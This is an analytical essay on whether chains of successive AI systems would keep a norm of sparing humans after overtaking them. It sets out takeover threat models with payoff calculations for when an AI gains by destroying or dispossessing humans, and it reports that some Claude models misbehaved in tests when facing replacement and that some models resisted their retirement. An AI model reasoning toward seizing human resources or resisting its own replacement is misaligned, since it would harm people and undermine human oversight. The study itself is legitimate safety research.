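Eriksson thinks the narrower rule would still cover most children, as well as people who are temporarily ill or injured. Those who become disabled later in life might also be protected, since healthy people know it could happen to them and might agree to insure one another. People born with severe disabilities would be outside any such scheme.

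Eriksson also accuses Vanderschraaf of inconsistency. He criticised Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of the bargain, when the bargain was supposed to explain them. She argues that Vanderschraaf does something similar when he drops the Contribution Requirement, because self-interested contributors have no reason to drop it, so the decision must come from a prior belief that justice ought to include everyone.

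### Looking for something the weak can contribute

One could also defend the theory by arguing that these people do contribute. Eriksson considers several versions of this reply and finds that each helps some people but not everyone.

Disability depends partly on how a society is built. Someone who cannot walk is much less disabled where there are ramps instead of stairs, and rehabilitation allows some people to work. But self-interested contributors would pay for ramps or rehabilitation only if they got back more than they spent. Some people with a severe disability in one respect contribute a great deal in another, as Stephen Hawking did in physics, but others can contribute very little in any area.

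Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggested that people with severe disabilities contribute by trusting others, which raises the general level of trust. Eriksson doubts that the extra trust would be worth as much as the support they need, and points out that other people can be trusting too. Some writers appeal instead to love. If vulnerable people were protected in return for the love they give a provider, their survival would depend on pleasing someone who could mistreat them with impunity. If they were protected because a provider loves them, many disabled children would be safe while their parents were alive, but not necessarily afterwards.

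People can also contribute by refraining from theft and violence, which makes others safer. Even those who can produce nothing can obey the law. But their restraint is worth only as much as the damage they could otherwise do. A purely self-interested person would give nothing in return for the restraint of those too weak to do harm, who by definition include Hume's creatures.

Some writers lower the standard further and count leaving others in peace as a contribution. That may entitle everyone to be left in peace in return, but someone who cannot work also needs food and care.

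### Duties of humanity

Sugden thinks that the Vulnerability Objection misreads Hume. In Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, justice is only the customary name for the rules that protect possessions, let people transfer property by consent, and require them to keep promises. People also have duties of humanity, which Sugden thinks Hume considered no weaker. On his reading, a father's duty to care for his children is just as strict as a debtor's duty to repay a loan. Hume wrote that the rich have a moral obligation to share their surplus with people in need. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law also required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local taxes.

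The duty to help someone who is suffering comes directly from sympathy. Respect for property begins as a convention among people who each gain from it, and only later comes to feel like a moral duty.

Sugden examines Vanderschraaf's argument using his own Mutual Aid Game, which models the collections British workers held for sick colleagues before the welfare state. In each period one worker is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. Under Sugden's standing rule from the 1980s, a worker who has lost good standing regains it by making his next required contribution. The group can include people who can never contribute by treating them as always in good standing.

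Suppose one of ten workers falls sick each period, each contribution costs the giver 1 and gives the sick worker 3, and five of the ten can never contribute. Each of the other five expects to receive 1.2 per period and give up 0.9, so they are still better off than with no scheme. A worker who skips a contribution keeps 1, but has a one in ten chance of being sick next period and missing help worth 12. If the scheme is very likely to continue, he does better to contribute. But if the five contributors covered only one another, each would give up 0.4, and their net gain would rise from 0.3 to 0.8.

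Sugden therefore agrees that such a rule can be stable, but denies that it is mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid starting with agreements between pairs of people, such as two farmers who help with each other's harvests. A self-interested farmer would never make such an agreement with someone who could not help in return.

He suggests two ways the vulnerable might still be included. People tend to extend rules beyond the cases they were made for, so "everyone who is not sick should contribute" could easily become "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Or members might find it inhumane to exclude people who could not contribute through no fault of their own. Once the wider rule existed, each member would have a self-interested reason to follow it.

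On this account, people adopt the rule out of compassion or habit, then keep it out of self-interest. That is a plausible history of how people came to protect the weak. It is much less reassuring for a recipient under the power of agents who feel no sympathy, because they would have no reason to adopt the wider rule.

### Possible, certain or likely

Van Schoelandt separates claims that critics have conflated. One is that justice as mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable. A single counterexample refutes this, and Vanderschraaf has supplied one. Another is that the theory does not guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this and says the theory's defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. An example in which the vulnerable happen to be protected will not satisfy critics who believe that justice requires equal concern for everyone in every situation.

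The remaining claim is that protection is unlikely. Van Schoelandt leaves this question to further research on the conditions that make people vulnerable and those that lead others to include them. Eriksson's objection is also strongest here, because she describes agents who have both the motive and the means to exclude the permanently weak.

A society might protect those who can never repay without owing them anything. Van Schoelandt notes that providers could give the vulnerable a share because the providers owe it to one another. In that case, the providers could also agree to release one another from the duty, and the vulnerable would have no grounds for complaint.

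Vanderschraaf concluded that the real danger was the opposite one, a theory that is "too inclusive". If those who cannot contribute need not do so, the theory may require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. Self-interest sets a limit, because each additional dependant leaves less for the contributors. In the example of the ten workers, the scheme is no better than no scheme once six of them can never contribute. The theory gives no principled way to decide which dependants to leave out before that point.

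### When inability looks like guilt

Vanderschraaf and Sugden both excuse people who are unable to give. In the usual models of standing, however, observers judge a donor by whether help arrived, so someone who wanted to help but had nothing to give loses good standing, just as a selfish person does.

*Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023) applies the leading eight norms to a population divided into two groups. Attempts to help sometimes fail in both groups for lack of resources, but more often in the poorer one.

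In an extreme case, the richer 70% of the population can always help and the poorer 30% never can. Under norms such as simple standing and stern judging, the model's equations imply that the richer group is always in good standing, but the poorer group only 23% of the time. People who can never help gain good standing only when they meet someone in bad standing, because refusing that person is justified. Those who follow the norm will therefore help members of the poorer group in fewer than one encounter in four, even though nobody is prejudiced against them. If the norm excused inability, they would receive help every time.

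Martinez-Vaquero then introduced a few intolerant agents, who regard every member of the other group as bad, refuse to help them, and think badly of anyone who does. Populations that resisted intolerance when resources were equal often became vulnerable to it as inequality grew. Poorer minorities were generally the first to turn intolerant, so the model does not simply show the strong turning on the weak. Once one group became intolerant, the other almost always followed, and after that no change in the distribution of wealth could restore tolerance. Redistribution worked most reliably before intolerance took hold.

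Two of the leading eight norms resisted intolerance in all conditions. Under both, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whether or not the donor helps. The other six norms were vulnerable, even though in most versions of the model an intolerant group gives up help that the other group could have provided. A group that shuts out people who can never help loses no future help by doing so.

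### When nobody knows who will stay weak

In these games, productive players protect the helpless out of self-interest, either because they take turns being helpless themselves or because they cannot tell who will stay helpless. Eriksson agrees that players can exclude the permanently inactive only if they can identify them. Otherwise, providers must share with all inactive recipients or none, and they will usually prefer to share with all unless too many are permanently inactive.

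Suppose that, with the payoffs used earlier, an ordinary player is temporarily inactive in 10% of rounds and faces a temporarily inactive recipient in another 10%. She then does better by sharing with every inactive recipient than by sharing with none, as long as she faces permanently inactive recipients in no more than about 14% of rounds. Up to that limit, she has a reason to protect people who will never repay her, because she needs insurance for the rounds when she is inactive herself.

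This protection depends on people being largely unable to tell who will never recover. Suppose an agent faces permanently inactive recipients in 10% of rounds, and a crude test identifies all of them but also misclassifies some temporarily inactive people as permanent. She loses 0.71 whenever the test misclassifies her and saves 0.29 whenever it misclassifies someone else. Even if the test is wrong about two thirds of the temporarily inactive, she still gains slightly by using it. Eriksson thinks it is usually fairly easy in practice to tell who has a severe and permanent disability.

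She suggests that when human moral intuitions evolved, keeping track of who would recover may have taken more attention than it was worth, so people who shared with all the weak did well. That could explain why so many people now feel that justice includes those who can never repay. But it would not give a self-interested agent any reason to share with them once the agent could easily tell who would recover.

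Philosophers can also introduce ignorance by assumption. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents or place in society. If the veil also hid whether they would ever be able to contribute, self-interest would lead them to protect those who could not. But as Sugden notes, Rawls set aside permanent disabilities severe enough to prevent people from cooperating in the usual way. Gauthier's bargainers have no veil and know exactly what they can contribute. A person who already knows she is strong has no selfish reason to choose as if she did not, unless she reasons like an updateless agent.

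## Whether the norm would cover humans

Suppose that a chain of AIs keeps a norm of sparing the weak, and that each AI can learn what its predecessor did. An AI that treats other AIs scrupulously might still be ruthless towards people, and its successor might not object. Premise 6 assumes that this won't happen.

### Four norms that a chain could keep

Proponents of the argument have different norms in mind. The 2023 letter expresses hope for an equilibrium in which agents do not eliminate their creators, whereas Assadi wants to protect every owner, however weak. Filan suggested that AIs might protect only those agents still able to do useful work. AIs could also agree to spare only one another.

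Suppose humans build A, A builds B, and B builds C, and each AI overtakes its maker. The table shows whom each norm protects.

| Norm | Does C spare B? | Does A spare humans? | Does B spare humans after overtaking A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare your maker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spare every weaker agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spare agents above some level of ability | If B is above it | If humans are above it | If humans are above it |
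| AIs spare AIs | Yes | No | No |

Each norm can protect B from C, but only the norm of sparing every weaker agent is sure to give humans lasting protection. The norm of sparing one's maker protects humans while A is in power, but A made B, so the norm doesn't require B to spare humans. That norm should worry AIs too, because an AI's successor may be a rival it had no part in building.

Any of the four can be an equilibrium. In the simple model of the chain, with p and q both 0.5, b = 100 and c = 1, an AI that breaks whichever norm is in force saves 1 and loses an expected 25, so it complies. If the norm is to spare every weaker agent, the first AI spares humans and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49. If the norm is to spare only AIs, the first AI can destroy humans without breaking the norm, and its expected payoff is 50.

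The AIs would therefore all do slightly better if they left humans out of the norm, just as Eriksson's productive players would if they left out the permanently inactive. But no AI can make that change alone, because if its successors still apply the norm to humans, destroying humans cuts its expected payoff from 49 to 25. Game theory shows that each norm could last once agents expected it, but gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

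Two people who have to meet in Paris and cannot contact each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower because it stands out. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. Assadi argues that secure property for all is a focal point, and considers three rivals to it: property only for a single dominant AI, only for AIs with superhuman skill at coordination, and only for AIs in general. Premise 6 depends on which of these four options would stand out to future AIs.

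### Drawing the line just below yourself

The best case for including humans is that an AI that destroys them could set a precedent for its own destruction. AI A might destroy humans on the principle that only AIs deserve protection. Its successor, B, sees the act, but the act fits other principles equally well, such as that the strong may take from anyone who cannot resist, or from anyone whose work has become worthless. Those principles would permit B to take from A once B has overtaken it.

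Assadi illustrates this with Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor whose poem begins "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews, which he assumed would go no further. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

A threshold based on relative ability rises as the strongest agent becomes more capable. Suppose that AI generation A is ten times as capable as humans, that each later generation is ten times as capable as the one before, and that the norm protects any agent with at least 1% of the strongest agent's capability. Humans are safe under A, just safe under B, and unprotected under C. A then loses protection under D, and B loses it under E. Every AI can see that the threshold will eventually pass it, so each has reason to want a fixed threshold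 well below its own ability. The ability to understand a contract, which humans have, might be a suitable threshold.

Every workable norm must draw a line between those it protects and those it doesn't. A norm with no exceptions would leave successors no line to move, but taken literally it would require an AI to spare insects and perhaps never to delete an obsolete program. The argument therefore supports a margin of safety. If the line is drawn below humans, successors would have to move it further to exclude A.

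The value of that margin depends on how likely the line is to move. Let x be the amount by which destroying humans raises the chance that a successor, having overtaken the AI, destroys it too. Sparing humans pays if

p × x × b > c.

If p = 0.5 and b = 100, x must exceed 2% when c is 1 and 40% when c is 20.

### Lines that might hold

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could exclude humans from the norm without alarming one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare an AI that takes human property to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him concludes he is a thief. Two AIs could likewise agree to leave each other's possessions alone without accepting that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

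An AI generation is less likely to end up excluded by a norm that leaves out biological minds than by one that leaves out less capable minds. Its successors will surpass it, so a norm based on ability could eventually exclude it too. Because it will never become biological, it could exclude humans on that basis without losing its own protection.

The closest thing to a test is how people treat animals. Humans have kept rules about killing and property among themselves while eating pigs and clearing forests, and people who eat pork don't fear that their neighbours will eat them. In his conversation with Filan, Assadi objected that most animals can't take part in human rules. He cited Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. If ants understood wages, they could clean the insides of pipes. Humans do understand trade, so Assadi expects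 AIs to include them at whatever level humans can manage. Amazon doesn't seize the stall of a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he may never understand how Amazon works.

Filan replied that animals, in some sense, understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi said that animals kill too, so they do not reciprocate. But the argument from successors does not require the weak to reciprocate. As Filan pointed out, it implies that people should spare pigs for fear that AIs will one day treat people as people treat pigs, but people still kill pigs.

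Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this danger, whereas AIs will know that more AIs are coming. This is fair, since for most of history humans had no reason to believe premise 1. It is a weaker explanation for people who study the risks of AI. Filan's impression is that they are more often vegetarian than the general population, but that most are not. The animal case therefore shows that a group can exclude others for thousands of years without endangering its own members, but it is weaker evidence about what agents would do if they seriously expected to be overtaken.

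People have also drawn lines between human groups. Assadi discusses the Cherokees, who had treaties with the United States and had successfully adopted more modern farming. Andrew Jackson's administration nevertheless took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes then trusted American offers less and the wars with them grew worse. But those tribes were on the same side of the line as the Cherokees. White landowners had little reason to think that they would be next. If AIs reacted the same way, the seizure of human property would frighten other humans but not A.

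The line between biological and artificial minds would also be hard to draw in some cases. Filan told Assadi that he would count a digital emulation of a human as human, even though it would run on a computer, as an AI does. Successors could also find equally conspicuous lines above A. For example, B might distinguish AIs built by humans from AIs built by other AIs, which would leave A unprotected. A sensible AI should therefore put x above zero. It is hard to say whether x is above 2%, but it would reach 40% only if the line were quite likely to move.

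### Respect for property as reassurance

Assadi's property version gives even an AI that will never become obsolete a reason to respect human ownership. Suppose the most capable AIs do 60% of all work, less capable AIs do 40%, and humans do none. If the most capable AIs seize what humans own, the less capable ones may fear for their own savings and strike or demand higher wages. The most capable AIs could survive a strike but might lose more from it than they gained from the seizure.

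As evidence, Assadi points to Russia after the revolution, when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and tried to move towards abolishing money. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. He acknowledges in his essay that the First World War and the civil war caused some of this damage. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed. Filan objects that humans who produce nothing could lose everything without any direct loss of output, so any fall in output would have to come entirely from frightened AIs.

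Filan also suggested that the strongest AIs might prefer to kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. People who conquered Alaska would not gain copies of themselves, so AIs may find conquest more tempting than people do. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, and that AIs facing seizure could wreck their own data centres, leaving nothing to steal. He added that an economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, in which case the conquerors would have to replace the ones they had killed.

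The reassurance works best if many kinds of AI grow up gradually inside the same legal system as humans. Assadi thinks it would fail if one AI could overpower everyone else, because no other agents would be left to draw a lesson. He gives a 5–10% chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that one AI could gain this power. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to say whether a single AI would dominate, and add that several AIs could merge into one.

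The history of conquest also suggests that AIs could take a great deal from humans without destroying confidence in property. As a reason to doubt that AIs would take everything, Assadi notes that the British did not confiscate everything in India, and that neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took all the property of those they conquered. But the same examples show that conquerors can take a large share from outsiders and still keep a working system of property among themselves.

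### When humans have nothing to offer

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects reciprocity to emerge among AIs because they could benefit from cooperating with one another. He argues that once AIs were far more capable than humans, humans would have little to offer them and would be "left out in the cold". He compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens, from which they have little to gain.

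Other sources of cooperation could leave humans worse off. Animals often favour their kin, and AIs that did the same would favour other AIs over humans, who are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Hendrycks doesn't expect a veil of ignorance to help much either, because people who imagine themselves behind one rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow.

Hendrycks's objection is decisive against proposals that rely on direct exchange, such as *AI Rights for Human Safety*. In the argument from successors, a later AI provides the reward, but the argument still works only if that AI wants to know how its predecessor treated humans. If it only wants to know whether others will cooperate with AIs, their treatment of other AIs is better evidence than their treatment of humans.

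The strong sometimes spare the weak even when no norm requires it. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligent AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants the zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes only part of what they have so that they stay.

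Where humans cannot leave, a patient AI taxes them. Let S be what it gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period from people with little left and no reason to work, and T what it gets per period from a moderate tax. If δ is the value it places on the next period relative to this one, it prefers the tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, δ must be at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

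In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can then make only enough zinc for themselves, which is too little to be worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Whether it will depends on β, the value it places on a later delivery relative to one now. It will pay if β is at least its gain from ignoring humans divided by its gain from trade. If those gains are 1 and 2, β must be at least a half.

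Thompson finds that human welfare gets worse as humans lose first the power to punish, then the power to leave, and then the AI's long-term interest in them. But all four cases assume that humans can produce something the AI wants. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage. An AI might mine zinc better than humans do but have more valuable uses for its computers. The defence fails if the land and energy that keep a person alive could run a machine that produces more. If an AI could use seized land to earn 4 per period without any humans, then s equals T, and no δ below 1 would make it prefer the tax.

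Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, but if they were permanently dependent, they might have nothing to pay with.

### What humans did with their own power

Humans come first in the chain, but they have long held power over weaker creatures. Settlers and sailors wiped out the dodo, and farmers now raise billions of chickens in conditions that Assadi finds disturbing. Of the possible norms, sparing every weaker agent would protect humans most fully, but it is also the one they have broken most.

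The consequences depend on which norm successors follow. Simple standing would allow A to destroy guilty humans, and stern judging would require it to. A successor that wanted the Earth could also use the humans' guilt as a pretext, and the accusation would be largely true.

Humans have reasonable defences. Nobody had announced such a norm when they began to farm animals, and most people never expected to need its protection. Individuals also differ greatly in how they have treated animals, and children have done little harm to anyone. A norm that judged each person separately, or judged only what people did once they could have known about it, would leave many in good standing.

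Humans may be able to improve their record only while they still hold power. Under the leading eight norms, they could regain good standing by helping others, but they could no longer help anyone once they were permanently dependent. Because the observers would be AIs, they might care more about how humans treated earlier AIs than about how humans treated chickens.

### Promises to retired AI models

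Companies regularly withdraw older models from service as they release new ones. Whoever keeps a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model again. Deleting every copy of the weights therefore comes much closer to destroying the model than withdrawing it does.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but does not commit to acting on them. Anthropic calls the policy a "small and low-cost first step". Keeping models available is much more expensive than storing their weights, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

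Anthropic later went further for one model. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to others on request. In its retirement interview, the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a place to publish weekly essays for at least three months. The company did not promise to do the same for other models.

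Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the original promises "steps beyond anything I’ve seen at other AI labs". OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to focus on more popular models. The announcement contains no commitment about the weights or any interests the models might have.

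Anthropic's promises are a real example of a stronger party preserving agents that newer ones have replaced, and later AIs will be able to read about these promises. Anthropic's motives overlap with those in the argument. It is unsure whether its models have interests that matter morally, and says it wants trusting relationships with them for both prudential and precautionary reasons. It also hopes to reduce the risk that a model facing replacement will misbehave, as some Claude models have done in tests.

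But as a precedent, this would give humans only limited protection. Stored weights do nothing until someone runs them. An AI that followed the same policy towards humans might keep their DNA and brain scans, and interview a few people first, without promising to act on their requests. Anthropic set a more generous example with Opus 3, but it has not extended that treatment to any other model.

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that Anthropic should not have committed to preserving model weights. He co-wrote the 2023 letter asking a future AI to spare its creators, and he takes the possible welfare of models seriously. But he thinks that if a deployed model turned out to have extremely dangerous capabilities, keeping its weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI could copy them out. He also argues that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid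 provoking an AI, it should never have deployed that AI.

His case for destroying a dangerous model is persuasive taken by itself, but an AI could use the same reasoning against humans. Filan thinks early AIs would want to kill humans mainly because humans might build rival AIs or interfere with their plans. An exception for dangerous agents could therefore leave humans unprotected for as long as they could do either.

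It is uncertain whether retired models have grounds for complaint. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that retiring them is disrespectful. Newer models show less aversion, which the group suspects may be a sign of damage. Anthropic cautions that a model's answers in interviews about its retirement can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. A later AI with better tools might determine either that humans wronged their models or that the models could not be wronged.

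### What kind of survival the norm would buy

Assadi points out that most of the matter humans control is outside their bodies, so an AI would gain almost nothing by turning people into paperclips. It would gain much more from their land, energy and factories. As Filan noted, people need some of those resources to live.

As an AI expands, sparing humans requires it to give up a smaller share of the resources it can reach. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. An AI still confined to the Earth would have to give up much of what it could reach. It would therefore be most tempted to take human property early on, and a promise to be generous later would not help people who had already died.

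The next table uses the earlier condition, p × x × b > c, with p = 0.5 and b = 100. The values of c are illustrative.

| What humans keep | c | Smallest x that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A reserve for a few thousand people | 0.01 | 0.02% |
| The lives of everyone, but little property | 1 | 2% |
| Their land, shares and savings | 20 | 40% |
| All of that, and the freedom to build new AIs | 60 | None |

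Even a slight fear of setting a precedent is enough to justify granting humans a reserve, but granting them property takes a much stronger fear. No level of fear may be enough to justify full self-government, because it would leave humans free to build an AI that could threaten the one in power. In the last row, even certain destruction by a successor would be an expected loss of only 50 for the AI, less than the 60 it would give up.

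An AI that wants to keep its own property after it loses power has some reason to give humans more than a reserve. If it keeps a few thousand people in captivity and its successor copies that treatment, the AI might be stored as a file and never run. But the successor might equally decide that the norm forbids only extermination, and then the AI would have given up resources to humans without being treated any better for it.

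A norm that requires only survival would also permit terrible lives. Cattle are in no danger of extinction because people find them useful, and Hendrycks says we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. An AI that kept humans in misery could keep a good reputation under the simplest version of the norm, because its successor would only need to see that humans still existed.

Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved humans would have a selfish reason to give them food, education and medical care, because healthy workers produce more. That reason disappears if the humans produce nothing. Even an AI with no wish to hurt them would gain nothing by giving them more space, company or medicine than they needed to survive. Each later AI would face the same choice when it took over the captives, so the norm could keep humans in those conditions for as long as the chain lasted.

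## What experiments with people and AI agents show

Game theory can show which norms selfish agents could keep, but not which ones they would adopt. Researchers have tested people and language models in games that share some features with successive AI generations, though most leave out the difference in power between generations.

### People who could help their predecessors

*Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment*, by Theo Offerman, Jan Potters and Harrie Verbon, reports the closest laboratory parallel to a chain of generations, an experiment with 77 people at Tilburg University. Players formed a line, and each chose once whether to help the player just before them. A player who helped earned 50 guilders if the next player also helped and 15 if not. A player who refused earned 70 guilders if the next player helped and 30 if not. After each choice, there was a 90% chance that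 another player would join the line. The last player earned 40 guilders regardless. Everyone could see all the earlier choices.

Suppose everyone follows a grim trigger rule, under which a player helps only if every earlier player did. A player who helps can then expect 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49 guilders, compared with 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 31 for one who refuses. Each player therefore has the same selfish reason to help that a successor has under premise 5.

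Players chose to help in only 5 of 31 cases, and the next player never helped in return, so helpers earned 15 guilders on average while refusers earned 37. Offerman, Potters and Verbon then gave other groups a recommendation from an earlier participant, which set out the grim trigger rule and explained why following it was in everyone's interest. Players in these groups helped in 11 of 30 cases, but refusers still earned more on average, 42.50 guilders against 36 for helpers.

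The players also wrote down what they would do in every situation they might face. Without the recommendation, 28 of 39 would always refuse to help. With it, 16 of 38 still would, and 20 made their help depend on what earlier players had done. That count comes from the 1998 working paper, but according to the abstract of the 2001 version of *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment*, most subjects ignored the past even after the recommendation.

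Advice could even reduce helping. When the researchers joined the written strategies into long simulated lines, helping in the group with the recommendation began at 37% and soon fell to 7%, below the 18% in the group without it. One stubborn refuser could make every grim player further down the line refuse too. A rule that excuses people for refusing a refuser, as standing norms do, raised the average to 23%, but only 2 of the 77 subjects thought of such a rule.

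The first player in the line made no choice, so nobody could reward that player for past help. Humans would be in much the same position when the first AI overtakes them. Under 10 of the 14 conditional strategies that subjects devised for themselves, the second player would refuse to help the first. Offerman and colleagues regard this as caution, since the second player has not yet seen anyone cooperate, but the first AI in a chain would have the same reason not to help humans.

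Punishment was unreliable as well. Five times, a subject who had chosen the grim rule on paper helped in live play when the rule required a refusal. Some people may have realised how harsh the rule was only when they had to apply it.

The stakes in this game favoured cooperation less than those in the argument about AI, because helping gave the other player only about twice what the helper gave up. If every successor who ignored the past refused to help, at least 43% of successors would have to respond to a player's conduct for helping to benefit that player. In the earlier chain example, where survival was worth 100 times what a player gave up by showing mercy, 4% was enough. The experiment shows that people can miss a cooperative equilibrium even after someone has explained it to them, but it doesn't show that an AI with so much to gain would refuse to spare its predecessor.

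### People who reward generosity to others

People do better in giving games when they play many rounds and change roles. In a standard experiment from 2000, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski let players give money to others who could not pay them back. Players gave more often to those who had been generous to someone else. Vallinder and Hughes cite this experiment and a later one by Ule and colleagues in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) as evidence that people are more inclined to help those who have helped others.

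This supports premise 4 in one respect, because people do use a stranger's record even when they owe that stranger nothing. But the players in such games soon need help themselves from others of equal standing. Players with a dozen more rounds ahead can also learn that generosity benefits them, whereas the Tilburg players each had a single turn.

### Ten generations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes studied whether language models would develop the same habit without being told to. They published their results in December 2024, and newer models have since replaced the three they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

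Each society had 12 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent started with 10 units and alternated between donor and recipient for 12 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. A donor could give any amount of its units, and the recipient received double that amount. Before deciding, the donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back. The agents did not know how long the game would last, so they could not reason backwards from the end.

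After the twelfth round, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the survivors for the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for 10 generations and repeated it five times with each model.

If every donor had given away everything, agents would have finished a generation with 30,720 units on average. The Claude societies ended with significantly more than the Gemini societies, which ended with more than the GPT-4o societies. Only the Claude societies reliably grew richer from one generation to the next. In each model's best run, the share that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

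Even Claude's success depended on how much the first generation gave. Cooperation took off in three of its five runs, where the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average. In the two failed runs, the first generation gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold is bound to end in mutual refusal. If a chain of AIs has a similar threshold, the conduct of the first few could matter a great deal.

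In another version of the experiment, donors could also pay to make the recipient lose twice as much as they spent. This made the Claude societies somewhat richer, although Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% and ended up much poorer than they did without the option. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65%, with little effect on their wealth. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to make the Claude societies richer, whereas Gemini agents punished so often that they destroyed much of their wealth.

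When donors could see only one round back instead of three, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared. This fits the theory that a norm needs some information about whether a refusal was justified.

Unlike in a chain of AI generations, an automatic rule decided which agents survived in these societies by removing the poorer half. No newcomer decided whether an older agent continued, and newcomers were no more capable than the agents they joined. The rule also gave agents a reason not to help, because a donation could lift a rival into the surviving half. The experiment shows that language models can sometimes pass on a habit of conditional giving, but it does not test whether a successor would spare a helpless predecessor.

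### Gossip among selfish agents

Vallinder and Hughes supplied every donor with an accurate record. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (February 2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues studied what happens when agents have to inform one another. They instructed each agent to pursue its own long-term interest, and no pair met twice. Only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. In one version, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

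The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models. Without gossip, these models never helped, since nobody else would have known. With gossip, they helped in most rounds, and their explanations often cited the help that a good reputation would bring later. When the game had a known last round, they mostly did not help even with gossip, as backward induction predicts. They helped less when the instructions gave little weight to future rewards, which fits the condition that Geng and colleagues derived for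 learning agents.

This is good evidence that a selfish language model can follow the reasoning behind premise 5. It also suggests that such a model would stop sparing others once it was sure no successor was coming. Some of the simpler chat models kept helping even when helping was not in their interest.

Gossip still worked fairly well when some agents lied. When two agents always refused to donate, praised each other and slandered everyone else, most models still earned more than the liars, partly because they compared public messages with their own experience. A successor in a chain would have no experience of how its predecessor had treated humans. The recipient in this game also survives to describe what the donor did, whereas an AI that exterminated humans would have killed the main witnesses.

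Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 and did not tell the agents what the numbers meant. Agents needed a shared idea of which behaviour deserved blame, as well as a way to report it.

### Known endings and changing models

Selfish calculation only partly explains these models' behavior. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Some of the games were ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the models knew which round was the last. A selfish player would refuse to cooperate in that round.

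Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth and last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds in such games. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may not tend to reason backwards from the last round.

A disposition like Claude's could help a chain more than good calculation would. In the earlier example, the enforcers who stopped the chain from unravelling were agents that keep a norm even when nothing can punish them. But Claude's restraint in a game among equals doesn't show that it would do the same towards an agent with no power.

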